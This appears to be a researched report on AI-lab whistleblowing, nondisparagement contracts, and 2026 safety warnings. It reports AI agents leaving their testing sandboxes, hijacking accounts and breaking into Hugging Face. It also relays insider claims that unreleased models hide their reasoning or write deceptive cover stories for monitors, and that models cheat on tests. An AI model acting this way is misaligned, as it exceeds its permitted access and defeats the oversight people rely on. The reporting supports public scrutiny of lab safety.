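| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Samuel Marks, 2026 | AI developers, especially senior ones, believe their technology could cause extinction | – |
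| Unnamed insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Unreleased models hide their reasoning and resist control in tests | Models smarter than people will be able to trick them |

### The complaints of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to prevent risks to humanity's survival, and promised to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, days after the company released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat", and Senator Warren's office (2024) later quoted this in a letter to Sam Altman. He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other parts of the company, according to a Washington Post article carried by ITPro Today as *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI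 Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024).

The closure of Leike's team is documented, but the claim that it was short of computing power rests on his word. He published no figures, and outsiders can't work out how much computing power went to safety research without OpenAI's records. Altman repeated the 20% commitment in the summer of 2024 and described it as covering safety work across the whole company. That is easier to meet than a commitment to Leike's research, because it can also include everyday work such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. On Altman's reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise even if Leike's team lacked computing power.

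In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. Employees had worried about the timetable, but the company's leaders went ahead. One former employee described the safety work as "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. When five senators followed up, a spokesperson said only that the company took its role in developing safe AI "very seriously" and would keep working with policymakers on safeguards.

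The Post's reporters thought the hurry had undermined a safety pledge OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. But the pledge was voluntary and set no minimum length for testing, so a week might have been enough to comply. Quick tests aren't necessarily bad, especially if the testers could reuse work from earlier models. A list of the tests that staff skipped or cut short would be better evidence than the number of days.

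OpenAI later admitted to putting a release ahead of testers' doubts on another occasion, which makes the employees' complaint more believable. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "off". *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a CNBC article carried by NBC Los Angeles, reports that the company afterwards called this "the wrong call". The article draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees of the big companies who said that development schedules were getting tighter. In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told his AI staff in a memo to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products".

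OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve powerful models before the companies deployed them. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it, as Senator Warren's office recounts.

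The letter to Altman cites the India test as evidence that OpenAI's leaders put profit before safety. The test is stronger evidence that a review process failed, because Microsoft ran it and the case against OpenAI's leaders depends on what they knew and when.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Sworn testimony is generally stronger evidence than an interview, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't show whether Campbell was right about the test.

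Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, and her answer doesn't establish that the model skipped the review. Still, her testimony and the India test suggest the same weakness in safety boards, which can stop a model only if executives submit it for review and wait for an answer.

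### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures. The New York Times first reported this on 29 September 2026, and DT Next reprinted the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

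The breach happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products because it expected the models to stay inside a "sandbox", an isolated testing environment. Instead, they reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private source code. They did much of this within 13 hours, and an unreleased model did most of the work, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had also left their testing environments and got into real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes.

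This is the best-evidenced of the 2026 warnings, because the Times's reporters saw the employees' messages. Before the breach, the employees had written about a specific weakness to people who could have fixed it. The executives answered and said no, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite accurate. Their refusal is arguably worse for OpenAI, because its leaders can't claim that nobody told them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) that the company should replace its management.

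Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was committed to safety and took all security reports seriously. He said OpenAI had internal channels for raising safety issues, had slowed some AI development, and was changing how it secured research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His statements do not contradict the employees' account of the emails.

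The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is worth looking for confirmation elsewhere. The best comes from OpenAI's own report on the breach, published on 26 August, a month before the emails became public. OpenAI wrote that the models had been running without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. An internal team had also noticed in late May that models were getting out of their sandboxes and onto the open internet. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

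OpenAI's account supports the employees, who said the company wasn't watching its models closely enough, but it also complicates their complaint. Somebody monitoring the models saw them reach the internet in May, yet the breach still happened in July. At least part of the failure lay in what the company did with the information it had.

Some activity went unnoticed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May. The agents apparently used them to look for weaknesses in the site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports no evidence that this earlier probing succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company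 had described. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign".

Better monitoring might well have helped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said at the end of October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have done, since it is easier to catch an attack when you already know how it unfolded. But it suggests that OpenAI could have built what the employees had asked for. The company left the employees' warnings out of its 31 August reply to questions from House Democrats, who later complained about the omission.

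Kokotajlo told the Times that "sloppy model training practices" had given the models a tendency to try to escape. According to OpenAI's report, the company had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent than many others and to work more closely with other agents. A model that keeps trying when something blocks its way is useful for long tasks, but it is also more likely to find a way around a barrier. Training for persistence could plausibly have led to the breach, but nobody has shown that it did. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes and attacks of their own, so OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation.

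Two OpenAI employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. The security company Hacktron had a similar experience in July, when it told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron had found a flaw in ordinary corporate security, so its experience supports the employees' complaint about testing only indirectly.

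### From "Pacing the Frontier" to Jacob Coxon

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed in July 2026, lab employees wrote that industry, government and society may need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. They did not demand a slowdown, and they warned that competition puts companies under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Senior signatories include Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

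Several of the people responsible for the labs' decisions signed this document, and it accuses nobody of a particular failing, so it would be odd to call it whistleblowing. It is useful as evidence because executives and their critics agreed about the obstacle, which is that a lab that slows down by itself expects to fall behind its competitors.

Jacob Coxon was much harsher when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had done pretraining research at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 before moving to Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. By those dates, he worked at OpenAI for about three years and at Anthropic for about two months, so he had much more experience to draw on in criticising OpenAI.

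Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI didn't understand what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise get there first. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* recounts that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chat. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, but didn't dismiss it as fake.

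These are judgements about priorities. Evidence for or against them would have to come from what the labs test, delay and spend money on, and Coxon's posts didn't include any. He came closest to complaining about a specific training practice when he asked other researchers whether they were prepared to launch advanced reinforcement-learning runs without fully understanding the resulting systems. He also urged them to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

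In his most famous line, Coxon wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that he had heard executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He gave his own forecast in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, saying that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was "correct". But his estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction covers the next ten years, not just the years before 2030. He stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk. He is worried about a future self-improving superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

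Hubinger's reply was more useful on Anthropic's own work. He said that the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc's article overstates this by saying that Anthropic is not on a path to a plan at all. Even Hubinger's milder wording is a significant admission from the person who leads the research.

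Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, within the next few years. He said this concern tends to grow with seniority, which, if true, would make it hard to dismiss as inexperience among junior staff. This is Marks's impression, and no one has yet tested it with an anonymous survey, but it fits what Coxon said about executives.

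In the same week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Some employees also pressed their executives for a pause until proper safeguards existed, according to The Irish Times.

The agreement among these insiders makes it less likely that Coxon misdescribed the mood inside the labs, but it is weaker evidence that the mood is justified. Their estimates are not independent, because they read much of the same research and talk to each other, and people who already fear AI are probably more likely to take jobs in AI safety. According to Fortune, sceptics instead think the companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt", and he had no obvious commercial motive, since he was leaving the industry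 altogether.

### What insiders told Axios about unreleased models

By November the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic had shifted to whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, they said, these models had become difficult or even impossible to control. Some people wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

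Insiders raised two problems with training. The first is a known weakness of reinforcement learning. A model may discover that cheating on a test earns a higher score, and the reward then reinforces the cheating, even if it involves getting around a safety guardrail. More capable models are better at finding such shortcuts.

The other problem concerns the "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Researchers have relied on it as a safety check because a person or another program can read it and catch a dangerous plan. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A lab that read only the cover story would conclude that the model was behaving well.

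A lab could check these serious statements against its own transcripts, but outsiders have much less evidence. The sources are anonymous, some of them work outside the two companies, and the article doesn't say how many saw the behaviour themselves or how often it happened. The description would fit a model that hides its reasoning in one test out of a million or in one out of ten. Inc. Russia points out that nobody can independently judge the scale of the threat because the details of the unreleased models are secret.

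Some public evidence supports the sources. DT Next reports known incidents in which OpenAI's systems hid their mistakes and made up data. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. That decision supports the claim that at least one model was unfit for release, but it also counts against another fear among Mills's sources, that executives will choose profits over safety.

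One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Insiders disagree about what follows from this forecast, and some think the problem of controlling advanced models is fixable. The article's headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", goes further than these insiders do.

Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea of keeping dangerous models in-house, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" because the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to how it uses its own models. The Hugging Face breach supports this objection, since the model that did most of the damage had never been released.

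### The labs' own calls for slower development

Anthropic responded to Coxon in September by saying it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" as well as its benefits. It said it built models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and that AI companies should work together "to pace how we release powerful models". On 10 September it also promised to keep testing "aggressively" for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The day before, it had published a report on its own hacking incidents, in which it said a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found nothing else as severe. In these replies Anthropic described real precautions with today's models, but did not provide the plan for superintelligence that Hubinger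 said was missing.

In a 3,800-word essay on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would go further than the slowdown Amodei proposed. Hubinger endorsed the essay the same day and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

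OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment about Coxon, but on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety requirements, citing concern that AI could speed up its own development. Altman told staff at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

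"Alongside rival labs" is an important condition. According to The Irish Times, the companies feared that an agreement to pause together could violate antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, and that Chinese developers would overtake them. Those are real obstacles, but they also mean that a lab can sincerely call for a slowdown and continue at full speed while it waits for the others.

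Both companies had made some changes on their own by November. OpenAI reported on 18 November that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to the company's internal safety standards. It had also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and stops any that look dangerous. A spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. Its spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

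These steps are more informative than the essays because the companies lost time by taking them. But they are self-reported, and a delay to one model doesn't show whether a lab has slowed down overall. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, describes both companies as willing to slow "aspects" of development or deployment, which is about as far as their statements go. Several senators who responded to her reporting wanted stronger restrictions.

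On 22 November Pachocki proposed that the industry agree on common limits for AI development, which labs would exceed only if they understood their models' behavior well enough. His essay included figures on OpenAI's pretraining progress, which outsiders rarely see, and Altman called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. The proposal would address the competitive pressure that Coxon and the July signatories described, but only if other labs accepted it. No binding industry-wide agreement existed when Axios published its report on 24 November.

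## How did labs bind departing staff, and what do their policies promise now?

Until May 2024, OpenAI put departing employees' vested equity at risk unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which they had to keep secret. That risk might have kept Jacob Coxon quiet a few years earlier. He still held equity in OpenAI, according to Mills, when he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibility in September 2026.

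### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which work somewhat like shares. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. Because OpenAI was private, employees couldn't sell the units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

New OpenAI employees signed paperwork agreeing that, if they left, they would sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity units, including vested ones. In a general release, a departing employee normally gives up any legal claims against the employer. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, found that nobody she interviewed at OpenAI had thought much about this requirement.

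The agreement that OpenAI sent people when they resigned went much further. Piper wrote in her first article, on 17 May 2024, that it banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Former staff also had to settle disputes by private arbitration and agree not to recruit their old colleagues.

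The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective. New recruits couldn't learn the terms from people who had left, and departing employees couldn't easily find out whether anyone else had refused to sign. If a former researcher never criticised OpenAI's safety work, outsiders couldn't tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

Piper obtained hundreds of pages of company documents for a second article on 22 May, which North County Cruisers reposts. In two cases, departing employees had seven days to sign their exit papers, although the original paperwork had allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, but an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said OpenAI was "just doing things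 by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

After one former employee turned down the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It warned him in new papers that he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. If he refused, he would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. This would have let OpenAI deprive him of the money while truthfully saying it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

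OpenAI had also written the incorporation documents of the company that held its equity so that it could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. It could also choose who took part in tender offers. The power over dismissed staff matters especially to whistleblowers, because a researcher fired after a dispute could lose years of past pay as well as a job.

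It isn't clear that a court would have enforced any of this, and Piper had doubts. The paperwork for new recruits required a general release without setting out its terms. If OpenAI could fill in whatever terms it liked, employees had agreed to something they hadn't seen, and courts can be reluctant to enforce such agreements. If the phrase meant only the usual waiver of legal claims, OpenAI had no right to demand a promise of silence as well. But departing employees had to risk a fortune to test this argument, and most signed.

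### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders might compensate him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he gave up was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time magazine later put the sum at about $2 million. If both figures are right, everything else the family owned was worth at most about $350,000:

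$2 million / 0.85 − $2 million ≈ $350,000

In return, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He admitted that he didn't yet know what he wanted to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. In June 2024 he told The New York Times about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India. This was new information, so he may have been taking a legal risk even without a non-disparagement agreement.

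OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Futurism called this a "cryptic denial" that seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account. But both accounts can be true if Kokotajlo left believing that he had forfeited his units and OpenAI never cancelled them. He confirmed in May 2024 that he still had them, so he probably lost nothing, though he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

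Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any of their equity vested, and he left sooner. Mills says he worked there for four months, while the dates in International Business Times imply about two. Employers commonly keep unvested equity when someone leaves, whatever that person later says about them, so Coxon's loss isn't evidence that Anthropic penalised him for criticising it.

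### What did OpenAI's executives know?

Altman apologised on X the day after Vox's first article. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

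Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff, in plain language, that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which contained the clauses giving OpenAI its powers over vested equity. When Piper asked how those clauses could have got there without his knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress but didn't directly answer.

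The evidence against Kwon is stronger because he signed a letter that explicitly made the threat. Altman's signatures on the incorporation documents make his claim of ignorance harder to believe, since the documents contained several passages of this kind and somebody had to decide to include them. But the signatures don't disprove his claim, because chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause.

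The timing also looks bad for OpenAI. If staff caught the problem about a month before Kwon's message, they knew by roughly the second half of April, yet exit papers from as late as 29 April still contained the restrictive terms. OpenAI said it had already been working on a fix, but announced one only after Vox published its story.

In an April 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the contract, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May 2024, so many people could confirm or dispute what he told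 staff. The declaration adds an insider's view to the signed documents, but it is one person's judgement of what Altman knew.

### What OpenAI changed in May 2024

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying that it hadn't cancelled their vested units and wouldn't, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also promised not to enforce their non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and apologised for not changing the language sooner.

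OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement clauses excluded agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a "majority" of past employees. OpenAI didn't say who was left out. Employees usually have to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception may have applied mainly to senior people, who also tend to know the most.

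Some former employees and observers doubted that the memo was legally binding, because it was a unilateral promise rather than a new contract, though a court might still hold a company to a written promise that people had relied on. A more practical worry among former employees was that OpenAI would exclude them from tender offers because of what they had said or refused to sign. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. But that statement addressed only where people worked, and as of late May, OpenAI hadn't promised never to exclude anyone for the other reasons.

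Still, the change seems to have had some effect. Several former employees publicly confirmed receiving the memo, and Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely, since most recipients had no particular reason to announce it. In April 2025 Markov was one of 12 former employees who asked a court to let them support Musk's case against the company. Under the old terms, this would have cost them much more if OpenAI had carried out its threat.

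### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Because whistleblower law offers little cover for warnings about dangers that are still legal, the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

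1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and won't punish that criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public as well as those three recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
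4. It won't retaliate against current or former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The word "hindering" in the first principle is well chosen because it covers blocking the sale of vested equity as well as cancelling it. OpenAI had already promised not to cancel vested equity, but refusing to let people sell it was the fallback threat in Vox's documents.

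The third and fourth principles depend on a distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders says he understood trade secrets and intellectual property to mean information about how systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, putting the company at a competitive disadvantage. He understood confidential information to mean any non-public information about the company, which includes trade secrets but also internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The executives' replies to the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 would be confidential under this definition, but probably not trade secrets.

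Companies had most reason to resist the fourth principle, since it would protect people who broke an NDA. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try that first. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. This gave companies a reason to set up such a process quickly, because the principle would then protect fewer leaks.

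However, the signatories didn't say who would decide that a process had failed. If a researcher reports that a model is unsafe, and the board investigates and disagrees, the researcher may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. A company that judges its own process will rarely conclude that it failed. An independent organisation could give a second opinion, but only if it could see enough evidence. There is also a risk that a well-meaning employee reveals a weakness in a safety system that attackers can exploit, so the exception needs to be defined carefully.

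The list of signatories suggests that OpenAI's staff were still nervous. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. OpenAI's memo had dealt with former staff and their equity, but current employees could also lose their jobs.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's contracts also led to a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* notes that the letter accompanied a formal complaint filed shortly before.

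SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from obstructing reports to the agency about possible violations of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement. So although the SEC's job is to protect investors, people worried about AI safety could bring it a complaint about OpenAI's contracts. The whistleblowers needed to show that those contracts could stop people from talking to the SEC, but didn't need to prove that OpenAI had built anything dangerous or misled an investor.

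Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays successful whistleblowers. A non-disparagement agreement without an exception for regulators would raise a similar problem, because reporting an employer for breaking the law could count as disparagement.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted the commissioners to immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's earlier NDAs and to review what the company was then doing about them. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) consistently calls the contracts illegal. The firm specialises in representing whistleblowers, and no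 regulator had ruled on the alleged illegality at that point.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements. That may well have been true for newly departing staff, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the past, since an agreement can deter reporting for years before a company withdraws it.

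Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, obtained a copy of the letter to Gensler and wrote to Altman on 1 August. He worried that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to government regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public cannot tell from the complaint or the commission's silence whether it opened one.

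### What the labs have promised since

OpenAI had a channel for complaints while its exit papers still put departing employees' equity at risk. In March 2024, after an outside investigation into the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, it announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. A worker could report a concern anonymously that spring, then resign and receive papers that barred them from ever criticizing the company.

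In October 2024 OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy", which covers internal reporting, bans retaliation and recognises the right of staff to go to government agencies. Because the policy is public, outsiders can compare it with the law and with what the company does, and staff can get independent advice on it before reporting anything. But OpenAI didn't adopt the fourth principle of the open letter, so an employee who took confidential safety information to a newspaper would still depend on whatever protection the law provided.

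Anthropic had also routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024. He said that the company had never tied them to vested equity, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since June because it had decided that their routine use conflicted with its mission.

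Severance is usually an extra payment, so someone who refuses to sign gives up a benefit they hadn't yet earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away past pay. But Anthropic's terms could still keep criticism from the public, and McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed one. He said they were free to do so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

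Anthropic put similar commitments into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Staff would be able to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it, and reports about that executive's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic promised protection from retaliation to anyone who made a report, and said it wouldn't use non-disparagement clauses to prevent safety criticism or hide that such clauses existed.

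This anonymous channel was designed for reporting breaches of Anthropic's own policy, so it wouldn't suit every serious concern. For example, Evan Hubinger's statement in 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence doesn't describe a breach. An employee with that kind of worry would need to be free to criticise the company openly, so the promise about non-disparagement is at least as valuable as the channel.

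Google and Meta ban retaliation in their public codes of conduct, but they wrote these for all employees, most of whom don't work on training frontier models. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among those that had not. The index noted that OpenAI published its policy after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms.

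The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each a D. The grades cover all of the companies' safety work, including risk assessment and plans for controlling very advanced systems, and whistleblowing was only one part of the governance section. Anthropic came first overall without having published its whistleblowing policy, so a good grade isn't proof that a lab's staff can safely speak up.

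Since January 2026 California has required the largest frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel, making part of the open letter's second principle a legal duty. The signatories also wanted access for former staff and a route to independent experts. Both matter most when management has already heard the concern and rejected it. An anonymous internal hotline could have hidden the names of the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, but their warning would still have gone to the same company.

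## Whom have labs dismissed after a dispute over safety or research?

Google in 2020–21 and OpenAI in 2024 and 2026 parted with researchers who had challenged them, and in each case the two sides disagree about why. A company that bans retaliation can still dismiss someone for criticizing it and give another reason, but it may also have a good reason to dismiss a critic.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

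Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and others, including the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. It describes the models as parrots that string words together from patterns in their training text without understanding them. Its main criticism of training data is that text scraped from the web overrepresents some groups and carries their prejudices, and that developers who collect more text than they can document don't know what is in it. The paper also criticises the amount of energy that training uses.

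In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's diversity efforts. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

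Google says Gebru resigned, while she says the company fired her. She had said she might leave, but only later and only if the talks failed. Google ended the talks and chose the date itself, so "dismissed" seems closer to what happened.

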